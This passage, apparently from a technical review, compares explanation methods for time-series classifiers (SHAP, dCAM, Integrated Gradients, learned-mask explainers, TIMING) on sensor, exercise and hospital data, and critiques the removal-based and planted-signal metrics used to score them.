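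Joining the channels end to end makes them harder to compare. In the jump data, two readings taken at the same moment in neighbouring channels end up 596 steps apart, so only a filter with a very long reach can cover both. With one model per channel, no model can compare channels.

### Jumps and barbell lifts

The jump data come from a motion sensor worn during a countermovement jump, in which the jumper dips before taking off. Each recording has 596 time steps and three channels, one for acceleration along each axis. There are 419 training and 179 test recordings in three classes: a correct jump, one with the legs bent in flight, and one with a stumble on landing. According to the experts who recorded the data, the differences between the classes are clearest on the y axis.

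The other dataset covers the Military Press, in which a person lifts a barbell from the shoulders to above the head. Singh, Bevilacqua and colleagues (2022), in *Fast and Robust Video-Based Exercise Classification via Body Pose Tracking*, filmed 53 volunteers and tracked 25 body parts in every frame with OpenPose software. They stretched each repetition to 161 time steps. The lifts are either correct or have one of three deliberate faults: a lopsided bar, a bar that does not come all the way down, or an arched back. Serramazza and colleagues used 1,452 training and 601 test recordings, and kept eight channels, the heights of the left and right elbows, wrists, shoulders and hips. Experts rank the body parts in that order, from the elbows down to the hips, which hardly move.

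No single channel is enough for the Military Press. ROCKET reached 60 per cent accuracy with the left elbow alone and 36 per cent with the right hip, where guessing would give about 25. The models with access to all the channels did better, with these accuracies in per cent:

| Model | Jumps | Military Press |
|---|---|---|
| ROCKET, multichannel | 87 | 87 |
| ROCKET, channels joined | 88 | 83 |
| ROCKET, one model per channel | 85 | 65 |
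| dResNet, multichannel | 82 | 79 |
| dResNet, channels joined | 91 | 68 |
| Ridge, channels joined | 44 | 61 |

dResNet is the residual network that dCAM explains, and Ridge is the linear model that had solved the 2020 synthetic data perfectly. Serramazza and colleagues conclude that joining the channels works as well as using a multichannel classifier. That holds for the jumps, where joining even helped. On the Military Press, it cost ROCKET 4 points and dResNet 11, so it is an acceptable shortcut for ROCKET but a poor one for dResNet. Separate models lost far more, probably because a lopsided bar shows up as a difference between left and right.

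### Scoring by a panel of other classifiers

To score the explanations, Serramazza and colleagues used AMEE, a framework that Nguyen, Le Nguyen and Ifrim (2024) describe in *Robust explainer recommendation for time series classification*. It is a removal test run on a panel of "referee" classifiers instead of on the explained model:

1. Train several accurate classifiers of different kinds on the original data.
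2. Run the removal test on each referee until the whole recording has been replaced, and take the area under the accuracy curve. A small area means that accuracy fell quickly.
3. Repeat with four kinds of replacement, which are the average or random noise, each matched either to the time step or to the whole dataset.
4. For each pair of referee and replacement, rescale the areas so that the best method gets 0 and the worst gets 1.

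If $\bar E_m$ is the average of the rescaled areas for method $m$, its "explanation power" is

$$1-\frac{\bar E_m-\min_j \bar E_j}{\max_j \bar E_j-\min_j \bar E_j}$$

The best method in a comparison always gets 1 and the worst 0, however good or bad they are. Adding a very bad method would raise the scores of the methods in between.

Using several referee classifiers protects against the quirks of any one. On a single-channel version of the jump data, Nguyen and colleagues found that random scores ranked above every real method when the referee was a residual network with 92 per cent accuracy. With all five referees combined, random scores received only 0.24.

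The 2023 study used three referees, ROCKET and two classifiers that turn stretches of the signal into words and count them. All three worked on the joined series. The results were:

| Method | Jumps: power | Jumps: time to explain | Military Press: power | Military Press: time to explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP on ROCKET, channels joined | 1.00 | 7.15 hours | 1.00 | 24 hours |
| dCAM on dResNet | 0.39 | 30 seconds | 0.33 | 15 minutes |
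| SHAP on ROCKET, one model per channel | 0.05 | 7.5 hours | not tested | not tested |
| Ridge weights | 0.00 | none | 0.00 | none |
| Random control | 0.99 | none | 0.07 | none |

SHAP did much better than dCAM on the Military Press data, which is the kind of data dCAM was designed for. SHAP took 96 times as long, but dCAM ran on a graphics processor and SHAP did not, so some of that difference is due to hardware.

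The jump results are weak evidence about either method, because random scores did almost as well as the winner. Serramazza and colleagues suggest that the quiet stretches after the jump caused this. The form of the control may also matter, because random scores for single cells scatter the replacements over the whole recording and distort its shape everywhere, while SHAP replaces one segment after another. Random scores for whole segments would be a fairer control.

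### What the referees cannot measure

Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that AMEE measures how informative the marked cells are for the classification task. As with ROAR, this differs from faithfulness. If dResNet relies on the hips but the referees can classify the movements from the elbows and wrists, a map faithful to dResNet gets a low score.

This may have happened with dCAM. Serramazza and colleagues averaged the scores for each channel over all recordings and scaled them so that the top channel had 1:

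| Body part (left, right) | Accuracy of ROCKET on this channel alone | SHAP | dCAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elbows | 0.60, 0.59 | 0.93, 0.86 | 0.53, 0.54 |
| Wrists | 0.57, 0.58 | 0.98, 1.00 | 0.73, 0.74 |
| Shoulders | 0.52, 0.49 | 0.82, 0.80 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| Hips | 0.39, 0.36 | 0.76, 0.77 | 1.00, 0.99 |

SHAP ranks the hips last, as the experts do, whereas dCAM ranks them first. dCAM may be wrong, but a channel that is nearly useless alone can still help in combination with others. For example, the height of an elbow in a video frame depends on the person's build and distance from the camera, and a network could correct for this by comparing the elbow with the hip. Expert opinion and single-channel accuracy can't rule out that dResNet does this, because neither involves dResNet.

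The set-up also favoured SHAP, because SHAP explained a ROCKET model trained on the joined series, and one of the three referees was the same type of model. No referee corresponded to dResNet.

### The same network for both methods

In 2024, Serramazza and colleagues measured how replacing cells changes the output of the explained model itself, as Turbé and colleagues had done, instead of using referee classifiers. They explained four multichannel classifiers without joining the channels: ResNet, dResNet, MiniRocket (a faster relative of ROCKET) and a Transformer called ConvTran. SHAP here means Shapley value sampling. For dResNet, they ran both SHAP and dCAM on the same trained network.

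They changed the test by Turbé and colleagues in two ways. They averaged the results over up to six kinds of replacement, because the choice of replacement can change which method scores best. They also ran the occlusion and Shapley methods on both segments and single cells, and averaged over four segment sizes.

Before averaging, they discarded any replacement whose score was less than 15 per cent above that of the random control. This removes uninformative tests, but also evidence that a method is no better than chance. The remaining scores are therefore better for comparing methods with each other than with the control.

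The values are areas under the removal curve, where higher is better. The "specialised method" is dCAM for dResNet and the best gradient method for ConvTran and ResNet. Neither dCAM nor gradient methods can be applied to MiniRocket.

| Data | Model | SHAP, single cells | SHAP, segments | Feature ablation, segments | Specialised method | Random control, single cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
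| Jumps | ConvTran | 0.777 | 0.741 | 0.677 | 0.683 | 0.500 |
| Jumps | MiniRocket | 0.632 | 0.621 | 0.519 | – | 0.433 |
| Jumps | ResNet | 0.648 | 0.634 | 0.577 | 0.575 | 0.365 |
| Jumps | dResNet | 0.559 | 0.587 | 0.453 | 0.469 | 0.385 |
| Military Press | ConvTran | 0.754 | 0.749 | 0.701 | 0.699 | 0.402 |
| Military Press | MiniRocket | 0.663 | 0.617 | 0.547 | – | 0.432 |
| Military Press | ResNet | 0.583 | 0.641 | 0.500 | 0.574 | 0.440 |
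| Military Press | dResNet | 0.400 | 0.519 | 0.368 | 0.358 | 0.349 |

One of the two forms of SHAP has the highest score in every row. On dResNet, SHAP beats dCAM on both datasets, and dCAM is barely above the random control on the Military Press. The referees alone therefore don't explain the 2023 result. SHAP still has an advantage in this test because both work by replacing cells.

Segments also removed most of SHAP's speed disadvantage. For dResNet on the Military Press, SHAP took 1.92 hours with single cells and 1.18 minutes with segments, while dCAM took 4.38 minutes. Feature ablation is faster still because it needs only one model run per segment. For ConvTran on the Military Press, it took 1.35 seconds, compared with 1.65 minutes for SHAP with segments. Serramazza and colleagues rank SHAP first for accuracy but call ablation surprisingly close.

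dCAM did much better when they compared maps with planted cells, using the eight-channel synthetic data in which the class depends on the sum of two frequencies. Its average precision on dResNet was 0.396, while the best of the other methods got 0.154 with single cells. In the removal test on the same data, however, dCAM scored 0.393, about the same as random scores at 0.391, and feature ablation scored 0.667.

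The class definition may explain the contradiction. In the half of the test recordings with a low sum, replacing the two fast waves leaves nothing that suggests a high sum, so even a perfect map may score poorly. On the planted cells, though, SHAP overtook dCAM once it used segments, which suit the long planted waves, and reached an average precision of 0.584.

### Where to cut

Equal-length segments are set without regard to the signal's shape, so they can split a meaningful movement. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* compared equal-length segmentation with seven algorithms that search for natural boundaries, such as points where the average level shifts. On five datasets, including the Military Press, the algorithms seldom improved the explanations enough to be worth using.

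Scores also need a correction when segments differ in length. Suppose a segment of 60 steps has a score of 0.6 and one of 10 steps has a score of 0.3. If every cell inherits its segment's score, a removal test replaces the long segment first. Dividing by length gives 0.01 per cell in the long segment and 0.03 in the short one, which reverses the order and makes each segment's cells add up to its original score. This correction improved the results in most cases where segment lengths varied a lot, and it changes nothing when they are equal.

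The number of segments made little difference on the movement data. The 2024 scores for SHAP with ConvTran on the Military Press data stayed between 0.743 and 0.757 for 5 to 20 segments per channel. On the synthetic data with ResNet, they ranged from 0.528 to 0.691, and 15 segments gave the best result.

### Choosing channels with an explanation

Serramazza and colleagues also tested the explanations by using them to select channels. If an explanation identifies the channels that matter, a model trained on those channels alone should do well. They returned to all 50 Military Press channels, the horizontal and vertical positions of 25 body parts, and explained ConvTran with ten segments per channel. They then averaged each channel's scores over all time steps and recordings and kept the top eight. SHAP and feature ablation gave the same eight channels, and ablation took about a minute.

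They then trained five classifiers on different selections of channels, with these accuracies in per cent:

| Selection | Channels | dResNet | ResNet | ConvTran | MiniRocket | ROCKET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by explanation | 8 | 77.1 | 74.6 | 82.8 | 81.0 | 85.5 |
| Chosen by experts | 8 | 78.1 | 77.1 | 84.4 | 76.9 | 83.1 |
| Chosen by an existing selection algorithm | 14 | 57.3 | 65.0 | 80.8 | 79.1 | 83.6 |
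| All channels | 50 | 50.4 | 61.5 | 83.1 | 80.5 | 82.3 |

The explanation-based selection matched the experts' choice overall and cut the data by 84 per cent. The two residual networks scored 27 and 13 points higher than they did with all the channels. The other three classifiers changed by about 3 points or less, and ConvTran, the model that supplied the explanation, lost 0.3. Differences of a point or two mean little with about 600 test recordings, especially since each figure is the best of five training runs.

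This is useful evidence for anyone who wants a smaller dataset, but, as with ROAR, it does not show that ConvTran, the model being explained, relied on the chosen channels.

Five of the eight selected channels are the horizontal and vertical positions of both elbows and the height of the right wrist, which fits the experts' view. The other three are the height of the left knee and the horizontal positions of the right ankle and heel, although Singh and colleagues report that the lower body stays mostly still during this exercise. The five arm channels might account for all of the accuracy, even if the explanation was wrong to select the other three. Training on the five alone would settle this, and training on eight randomly chosen channels would show how much of the gain comes from having fewer channels.

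## Explainers built for time series against Integrated Gradients

dCAM was not the only explainer designed for signals. FIT, WinIT, Dynamask, Extrmask, ContraLSP, TimeX and TimeX++ appeared between 2020 and 2024, each with experiments in which it outscored Integrated Gradients on most measures. This seemed natural, because Integrated Gradients takes no account of the order of the time steps. But when Jang, Kim and Yang (2025), in *TIMING*, tested all seven on hospital data with a measure of their own, Integrated Gradients beat every one of them.

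### Explaining a prediction that keeps changing

Many hospital models update their prediction whenever new measurements arrive. Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *What went wrong and when?*, designed FIT to find out which new reading moved the prediction. The score of channel $i$ at step $t$ is

$$R_{i,t}=\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y\mid X_{1:t})\,\|\,p(y\mid X_{1:t-1})\big)-\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y\mid X_{1:t})\,\|\,p(y\mid X_{1:t-1},x_{i,t})\big)$$

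KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ. The first term is the total shift in the prediction at step $t$. The second is the part of that shift left unexplained when only channel $i$'s new reading is known. A generative network, trained on the same kind of data, fills in the other channels with plausible values.

Suppose a patient's predicted risk of death rises from 10 to 40 per cent when new laboratory results arrive. The first term is then 0.31. If the new lactate reading alone raises the risk to 40 per cent, the second term is zero and lactate scores 0.31. If it raises the risk only to 25 per cent, the second term is 0.05 and lactate scores 0.26.

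FIT looks only at the prediction made at the same step, so it misses delayed effects. WinIT, which Leung, Rooke and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction*, introduced, also looks at later predictions. It deals with another problem too, which is that removing one reading achieves little if the next is nearly the same. WinIT therefore removes whole stretches of a channel and subtracts one effect from another. If $\Delta_i(a,b)$ is the change in the prediction at step $b$ when generated values replace channel $i$ from step $a$ to step $b$, the score of step $a$ is

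$$\Delta_i(a,b)-\Delta_i(a+1,b)$$

averaged over the predictions in a window after $a$. For example, a spike at step 10 might raise the prediction at step 12 by 0.5. Removing steps 10 to 12 changes the prediction by 0.5 and removing steps 11 and 12 changes nothing, so step 10 scores 0.5. Step 9 scores zero, because removing steps 9 to 12 has the same effect as removing steps 10 to 12.

On artificial data in which the label changes some time after a spike, WinIT had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.996, compared with 0.421 for Integrated Gradients and 0.002 for FIT.

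### Two answer keys for one dataset

Most of these methods were tested on the State data, an artificial dataset that Tonekaboni and colleagues created. It has three channels and a hidden state that switches between two values. The label depends on the second channel in one state and on the third in the other.

Tonekaboni and colleagues counted a cell as important only if it was in the relevant channel at the moment the state changed. Against this ground truth, FIT scored 0.171 and Integrated Gradients scored 0.041. The researchers noted that gradient methods find the right channel but keep giving it high scores for as long as the state lasts, which counts as an error under this definition.

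Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021), in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, pointed out that the label depends on exactly one cell at every step, and they marked all of those cells as correct. With this new answer key, Integrated Gradients scored 0.79, second to their method, Dynamask, which scored 0.85. The other methods, including FIT, scored 0.70 or less. Much of the rise in scores is due to chance, since a third of the cells now count as correct, but Integrated Gradients, which had ranked below FIT, also now ranked above it.

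Even the second key may not match what a network uses. The network has to infer the hidden state to determine which channel matters, and both candidate channels carry information about that state. Each channel's mean differs by 2 between the states, while its values have a standard deviation of only about 0.9. A faithful map could therefore mark two cells at many steps, and one of them would be wrong according to the key.

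FIT did better than Integrated Gradients on one of two tests with real patient records and worse on the other. Tonekaboni and colleagues used MIMIC-III, which holds records from about 40,000 intensive-care patients in Boston, and removed the 50 readings that each method scored highest for each patient. For a model that predicts death, the AUC fell by 0.133 with FIT and 0.056 with Integrated Gradients. For a model that predicts treatments such as ventilation, it fell by 0.050 with FIT and 0.068 with Integrated Gradients. The test on deaths used only patients whose predicted risk had changed sharply, which suits FIT because it scores changes.

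### Learning which cells to keep

Dynamask, Extrmask and ContraLSP search for a small set of cells that is enough to preserve the prediction. Each trains a mask $M$ with a value between 0 and 1 for every cell and blends the recording with replacement values $V$:

$$\tilde X = M\odot X+(1-M)\odot V$$

Here $\odot$ is cell-by-cell multiplication. Training pushes the mask towards zero while keeping the model's output for $\tilde X$ close to its output for $X$. The explanation is the set of cells whose mask values stay high. The three methods differ mainly in the replacement values.

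Dynamask perturbs the input with a moving average of the same channel or a blur along the time axis. The user sets the share of cells to keep, and the method can search for the smallest share that reproduces the prediction within a given error. An optional penalty discourages jumps in the mask from one time step to the next.

Local averages can mislead when a signal repeats. Enguehard (2023), in *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions*, gives the example of a trace with regular spikes. Flattening one of them makes the input look unusual and may change the output, even if the model pays no attention to ordinary spikes. A better replacement would be another spike. Extrmask therefore trains a recurrent network to produce the replacement values together with the mask:

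$$\min_{M,V}\ \|M\|_1+\|V(X)\|_1+\mathcal{L}\big(f(X),f(\tilde X)\big)$$

The first term keeps the mask small, and the last, $\mathcal{L}$, measures the change in the output. Without the middle term, the network could copy the recording into $V$, and an empty mask would then preserve the prediction perfectly.

However, the middle term pulls the replacements towards zero, which may itself be an unusual value. *Explaining Time Series via Contrastive and Locally Sparse Perturbations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces ContraLSP to avoid this. It sorts the replacement series into two groups by similarity and trains each series to move closer to the opposite group than to its own. The replacements should then look like real recordings but carry little information about the original class. Liu and colleagues concede that the replacements may not differ enough, because the grouping does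 not use class labels. ContraLSP also pushes most mask values to almost exactly 0 or 1.

### Why near-binary masks get high recall

These papers use the 2021 definitions of AUP and AUR, which average over all thresholds from 0 to 1. A planted cell with a score of 0.3 counts as found at 30 per cent of those thresholds, so AUR is the average score of the planted cells. It depends on how close the scores are to 1 as well as which cells rank highest.

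This explains why Integrated Gradients had a low AUR when Crabbé and van der Schaar compared Dynamask with it on a known formula. The formula's output at each relevant step is the sum of the squares of the relevant cells. Integrated Gradients with a zero reference gives each of those cells exactly its square and every other cell zero, which describes the formula perfectly. Its AUP was 0.99 but its AUR was only 0.14, while Dynamask's AUR was 0.58 and 0.68 in two versions of the test. Among a hundred or so normally distributed values, the largest square is typically about seven times the average square, so when the largest score is scaled to 1, the average is about 0.14. Liu and colleagues later reported an AUR of 0.97 for ContraLSP on a similar test, against 0.13 for Integrated Gradients.

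Crabbé and van der Schaar also introduced two measures, mask information and mask entropy, and Dynamask came first on both. These measures too favour values near 1 over graded scores.

Results on the State data vary greatly from one research group to another, although all of these groups count one cell per step as correct:

| Who ran the test | Dynamask: AUP | Dynamask: AUR | Integrated Gradients: AUP | Integrated Gradients: AUR |
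|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crabbé and van der Schaar | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Enguehard | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| Liu and colleagues | 0.36 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.34 |

A random map would have a precision of about 0.33, so Dynamask, which was excellent in its inventors' tests, was barely better than chance in Liu and colleagues' experiment. A mask that keeps nearly every cell would get such scores, so the later groups may have let Dynamask keep too many. Extrmask had an AUR of 0.78 in Enguehard's own test and 0.77 in Liu and colleagues', but only 0.012 in Jang and colleagues'.

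The results for Integrated Gradients probably shifted because the groups used different methods to convert its scores, which can be negative, to a scale from 0 to 1. Mapping the lowest score to 0 and the highest to 1 puts an original score of zero somewhere in the middle, so most cells look important. Crabbé and van der Schaar indeed found that Integrated Gradients marked 87 per cent of the cells. Taking absolute values and dividing by the largest leaves most cells near zero, which raises precision and lowers recall.

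### TimeX and TimeX++

In 2023, Queen, Hartvigsen and colleagues, in *Encoding Time-Series Explanations through Self-Supervised Model Behavior Consistency*, tried to avoid feeding altered recordings to a model that had never seen any. Their method, TimeX, copies the model's encoder, the part that turns a recording into a list of numbers $z$, and trains the copy on masked recordings. A second network produces the masks. The copy should place recordings in the same arrangement as the original does, so training minimises

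$$\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j}\big(D(z_i,z_j)-D(z^E_i,z^E_j)\big)^2$$

where $D$ is a measure of distance, $z$ and $z^E$ come from the original and the copy, and $N$ here is the number of recordings in a training batch. Another term keeps their predictions in line.

TimeX mask values are either 0 or 1. Queen and colleagues argue that partial masking can leave a pattern intact while ranking its cells wrongly. Suppose a model's prediction depends on the highest value in a recording. A peak of 10 with a mask value of 0.5 becomes 5, and a reading of 3 with a mask value of 0.9 becomes 2.7. The peak is still the highest value, so the prediction doesn't change, even though the unimportant reading has the higher mask value.

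*TimeX++* objected that TimeX needs access to the model's internals, and that the copy can learn to predict the class from which cells the mask keeps. For instance, the mask could keep a cell with a very high value for one class and a cell with a very low value for another, whether or not the original model uses those cells. TimeX++ keeps the original model and trains a network to turn each mask into a complete, realistic recording that should receive the same prediction.

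This also has a loophole, because the network receives the entire recording along with the mask and could put information from the dropped cells back in. Only a penalty prevents this, by keeping the network's output close to a version of the recording with noise in the dropped cells. Without the penalty, the area under the precision-recall curve on heart recordings fell from 0.660 to 0.152.

TimeX++ did better than TimeX on those recordings, 0.660 against 0.472, and had the best area on four artificial datasets. The correct region in the heart recordings was the QRS interval, the sharp central part of the beat, so that comparison measures agreement with medical knowledge rather than faithfulness. The same experiments also compared Integrated Gradients with two of the earlier explainers for time series:

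| Data | Integrated Gradients | Dynamask | WinIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreqShapes | 0.752 | 0.220 | 0.507 |
| SeqComb-UV | 0.576 | 0.442 | 0.457 |
| SeqComb-MV | 0.330 | 0.314 | 0.281 |
| LowVar | 0.869 | 0.139 | 0.167 |
| Heart recordings | 0.418 | 0.328 | 0.305 |

Integrated Gradients ranked first of the three methods on all five datasets. This is stronger evidence for it than most, because the team was promoting a different method. The team did not include Integrated Gradients in its removal test on five other datasets.

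### When opposite effects cancel

Integrated Gradients gives each cell a signed score, which is positive if the cell raised the probability of the predicted class and negative if it lowered it. A learned mask shows only how much a cell matters. The sign is important to a doctor, who would want to know whether a low blood pressure raised or lowered the predicted risk.

Jang and colleagues argue that the usual removal test puts signed methods at a disadvantage. Because it replaces the top cells together and measures only the net change in the output, opposite effects cancel. Take a model in which four cells contribute +0.3, −0.3, +0.1 and +0.1 to the output. Adding up the change after each separate removal gives a different picture from the net change:

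| Cells removed | Net change | Sum of the separate changes |
|---|---|---|
| +0.3 and −0.3 | 0 | 0.6 |
| +0.1 and +0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

On the net change, a map that picks the two weakest cells beats one that picks the two strongest.

The effect appeared in a test on a network that predicts deaths in MIMIC-III. Replacing the 10 per cent of cells with the largest Integrated Gradients scores, regardless of sign, left 97.4 per cent of predictions unchanged. Replacing the 10 per cent with the most positive scores left only 85.5 per cent unchanged. The learned-mask methods had less effect than this, leaving 93.0 per cent unchanged for Extrmask, 98.1 for ContraLSP and 99.1 for TimeX++. Changing only the ranking therefore moved Integrated Gradients from an ordinary result to the best one.

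Jang and colleagues take this as proof that the test is flawed, but it could equally mean that researchers had used the scores badly. To find the cells that support a prediction, researchers should rank those with positive scores first, as in the benchmark by Turbé and colleagues. Ranking by absolute value instead identifies cells that affect the output in either direction.

For that second question they propose Cumulative Prediction Difference, or CPD. It removes cells one at a time, starting with the largest absolute score, and adds up the changes:

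$$\mathrm{CPD}=\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\big\|F(X^{\uparrow}_k)-F(X^{\uparrow}_{k+1})\big\|_1$$

$F$ is the list of class probabilities and $X^{\uparrow}_k$ is the recording with its $k$ highest-scored cells removed. A higher CPD is better. Cumulative Prediction Preservation is the same sum with the lowest-scored cells removed first, and a lower value is better. In a two-class task every change counts twice, since one probability falls by as much as the other rises.

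### The hospital results

Jang and colleagues ran both kinds of test on the same GRU, a recurrent network similar to the LSTM, and used zero as the replacement value. TIMING is their own variant of Integrated Gradients.

| Method | CPD, 50 cells | CPD, 100 cells | Predictions unchanged after replacing 20% of cells | Fall in the predicted class's probability, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIMING | 0.366 | 0.505 | 97.5% | 0.4 |
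| Integrated Gradients | 0.342 | 0.469 | 97.4% | 0.1 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.327 | 0.447 | 97.5% | 0.6 |
| Extrmask | 0.204 | 0.281 | 93.2% | 23.4 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.142 | 0.189 | 97.4% | 0.0 |
| TimeX | 0.064 | 0.101 | 97.4% | −1.7 |
| Dynamask | 0.052 | 0.079 | 97.4% | 1.6 |
| TimeX++ | 0.027 | 0.051 | 98.7% | −0.9 |
| WinIT | 0.020 | 0.038 | 98.9% | 0.3 |
| Feature occlusion | 0.016 | 0.034 | 99.1% | −0.3 |
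| FIT | 0.015 | 0.032 | 99.1% | 0.0 |
| ContraLSP | 0.013 | 0.028 | 92.1% | 12.7 |

The last column refers to the same 20 per cent of cells. Extrmask and ContraLSP have by far the largest effects there, but the gradient methods lead on CPD. Jang and colleagues attribute this difference to learned masks ignoring cells that count against the prediction. This is plausible because a mask trained only to preserve a prediction can drop such cells without penalty. Jang and colleagues also found that removing the cells that the mask methods ranked lowest changed the output noticeably.

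Cancellation cannot be the whole explanation for ContraLSP, however, because the two tests also remove different numbers of cells. Each patient has 1,536 cells, so 20 per cent is 307. CPD sums the separate changes, so it can never be smaller than the net change. In a two-class task, a fall of 12.7 points therefore means that ContraLSP's CPD must reach at least 0.25 after 307 cells. It was only 0.028 after 100, so most of the effect came from the cells ranked between 101 and 307. Ties may be responsible. ContraLSP is designed to find the set of important cells, while CPD tests their order, which means little if a near-binary mask gives hundreds of cells a score of almost exactly 1.

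Feature occlusion scored suspiciously low. If it had replaced each cell with zero, as the test does, its top-ranked cell would by definition be the one whose removal changes the output most. Jang and colleagues note that occlusion can use either zeros or random noise, and the use of noise may explain the low score.

Integrated Gradients had a higher CPD than the learned-mask methods Extrmask, ContraLSP and TimeX++ on all six real datasets, whether values were replaced with zero or the average. Its CPD was also higher when the MIMIC-III model was a convolutional network or a Transformer.

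Some of the competitors may not have been working properly. On Wafer, a set of single-channel recordings from chip factories, TimeX++ had a CPD of 0.000 after 10 per cent of the cells were removed, meaning the model's output did not change. When its inventors tested TimeX++ on the same data, the model's performance score was about 0.40 after they used the method to remove 10 per cent of the cells, compared with 0.99 after random removal. They were explaining a Transformer, while Jang and colleagues were explaining a GRU, but the complete lack of effect suggests that the explainer had failed to train.

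### Finding the planted cells but not moving the output

CPD and planted-signal tests can disagree too. Switch-Feature is another artificial dataset in which a hidden state decides which channel determines the label. Jang and colleagues report these results:

| Method | CPD | AUP | AUR |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIMING | 0.208 | 0.926 | 0.434 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.196 | 0.918 | 0.433 |
| Extrmask | 0.174 | 0.978 | 0.745 |
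| ContraLSP | 0.158 | 0.970 | 0.851 |
| Dynamask | 0.069 | 0.362 | 0.754 |

ContraLSP has the best AUR for finding the planted cells but a lower CPD than Integrated Gradients. Jang and colleagues conclude that ContraLSP matches how the data were made but explains the model less well. The two metrics conflict less than they appear to, because much of ContraLSP's lead over Integrated Gradients in AUR comes from its near-binary scores. The two methods differ by only 0.05 in precision.

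### What CPD rewards

The new measure, CPD, also has biases. It counts every change in the output, including changes that later removals reverse, and the order in which cells are removed can affect the total. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that alternating positive and negative cells inflates CPD, and they ask users not to arrange cells by sign.

This effect can be large. Classifiers usually add up evidence on a log-odds scale, where 0 means a probability of 0.50, and then convert the total to a probability. Suppose that four cells contribute +2, +2, −2 and −2. They are equally strong, so every order is equally correct. Removing the two positive cells first lowers the probability from 0.50 to 0.12 and then to 0.02, and removing the two negative cells raises it to 0.12 and then to 0.50. These changes add up to 0.96. If positive and negative cells are removed alternately, the probability moves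 between 0.50 and 0.12 four times, and the changes add up to 1.52.

CPD can therefore penalise a map whose top cells all push the prediction the same way, because the probability soon gets close to 0 or 1 and can then change little. This is the opposite of the bias that Jang and colleagues set out to remove. It may account for part of the gap between the CPD of 0.342 when Integrated Gradients scores were ranked by size and 0.248 when positive scores were ranked first.

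CPD also adds up small, meaningless fluctuations. If each removal moved the probability by 0.2 percentage points in a random direction, 50 removals would give a CPD of 0.2 in a two-class task, about the same as Extrmask's. The published results have no random control to measure this background. But the lowest scores in the hospital table are below 0.02, so removing 50 cells can leave this network's output almost unchanged, and the lead of Integrated Gradients is too large to be only noise.

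A more serious concern is that Jang and colleagues used zero both as the reference for Integrated Gradients and as the replacement value in the main test, so the method estimates the effect of almost the same change that the test makes. Missing hospital readings, which the team filled with a constant, could add to this advantage. If that constant was zero, replacing a filled cell changes nothing. Integrated Gradients would give such cells a score of zero and never select them for removal, while other methods might.

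When 10 per cent of the cells are removed and replaced with the average instead of zero, the CPD of Integrated Gradients on MIMIC-III drops from 0.549 to 0.243, and that of Extrmask drops from 0.305 to 0.154. GradientSHAP moves slightly ahead of Integrated Gradients, with 0.250. The gradient methods still lead, so the choice of zero does not fully explain the result. Both replacements can produce recordings unlike any in the training data, and CPD does not prevent this.

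### TIMING

Integrated Gradients shrinks the entire recording towards zero, so the cells keep their proportions and the model never sees a familiar signal with one part missing. TIMING leaves random segments at their actual values and shrinks the rest:

$$R_{i,t}=x_{i,t}\;\mathbb{E}_M\!\left[\int_0^1\frac{\partial S_c\big(\alpha\,M\odot X+(1-M)\odot X\big)}{\partial x_{i,t}}\,d\alpha\ \Big|\ M_{i,t}=1\right]$$

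$M$ is 1 for cells that shrink and 0 for the rest, and each cell's average covers only the masks in which it shrinks. The method draws a new mask at every point along the path, so it needs about as many gradient calculations as Integrated Gradients and takes 0.04 seconds per patient. The scores no longer add up to the difference between the output and the reference output.

On the hospital data, with zero as the replacement, TIMING's CPD of 0.366 is only 0.024 above that of Integrated Gradients, and each figure has a standard error of 0.021. TIMING might still have scored higher in all five cross-validation runs, but Jang and colleagues do not report the differences for each run. With the average as the replacement, the lead shrinks to 0.005, with standard errors of 0.011. Keeping random single cells instead of segments gave a CPD of up to 0.354 with zero as the replacement, so about half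 of TIMING's gain there came without using time order.

TIMING's gains are clearer on simulated boiler data with 20 sensor channels, where its CPD was 1.578 against 0.752, and on Wafer, where it was 0.674 against 0.500. Some of this may reflect a match between method and measure, since the first steps of CPD also remove a few cells from an otherwise intact recording. A test by another group, using a measure that resembles neither method, would show how much of the gain remains.

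## When the removal test itself misleads

CPD on the hospital data changed greatly with the replacement value, and other removal tests have the same weakness. Three studies from 2025 examine this weakness and two others. A removal test's result can depend on the class of the recording, and it can contradict the result of a planted-signal test on the same model. Nearly all the data in these studies have one channel, so applying the findings to multichannel signals requires some inference.

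### Twenty-three ways to remove a reading

Šimić, Veas and Sabol (2025), in *A comprehensive analysis of perturbation methods in explainable AI feature attribution validation*, compared 23 replacement rules on five one-channel datasets. Earlier benchmarks also used FordA and Wafer. FordB contains noisier engine readings of the same kind as FordA, and the other two datasets contain fetal heart recordings. For each dataset, they trained 30 networks of each of five types: two convolutional types (ResNet and Inception), an LSTM, a vision transformer and a multilayer perceptron, the simplest kind of neural network. They kept the five best networks of each type and explained them with 11 attribution methods and a random control.

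| Kind of replacement | Rules | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberately extreme values | 2 | 100 times the largest value in the recording, positive or negative |
| Constants | 4 | zero, the recording's average, the last value before the gap |
| Noise and distortion | 6 | random values, the stretch played backwards, the Laplace filter |
| Smoothing | 2 | Gaussian blur |
| Filling in from neighbours | 9 | a straight line across the gap, a copy of the preceding stretch |

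They replaced stretches covering 2.5 or 10 per cent of the recording, one after another, until they had replaced half of it. They did this twice for each map, starting once with the highest-scored stretch and once with the lowest.

A second run of the removal test, which replaces the lowest-scored stretches first, helps detect distribution shift. If the replacement values themselves disrupt the network's predictions, the predicted probability drops sharply even in this run.

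### DDS, PES and CMI

Let $M_i$ be the probability at step $i$ when the most important stretches go first, and $L_i$ the probability when the least important go first. The Decaying Degradation Score, or DDS, adds up the gaps between the two curves and gives early steps more weight:

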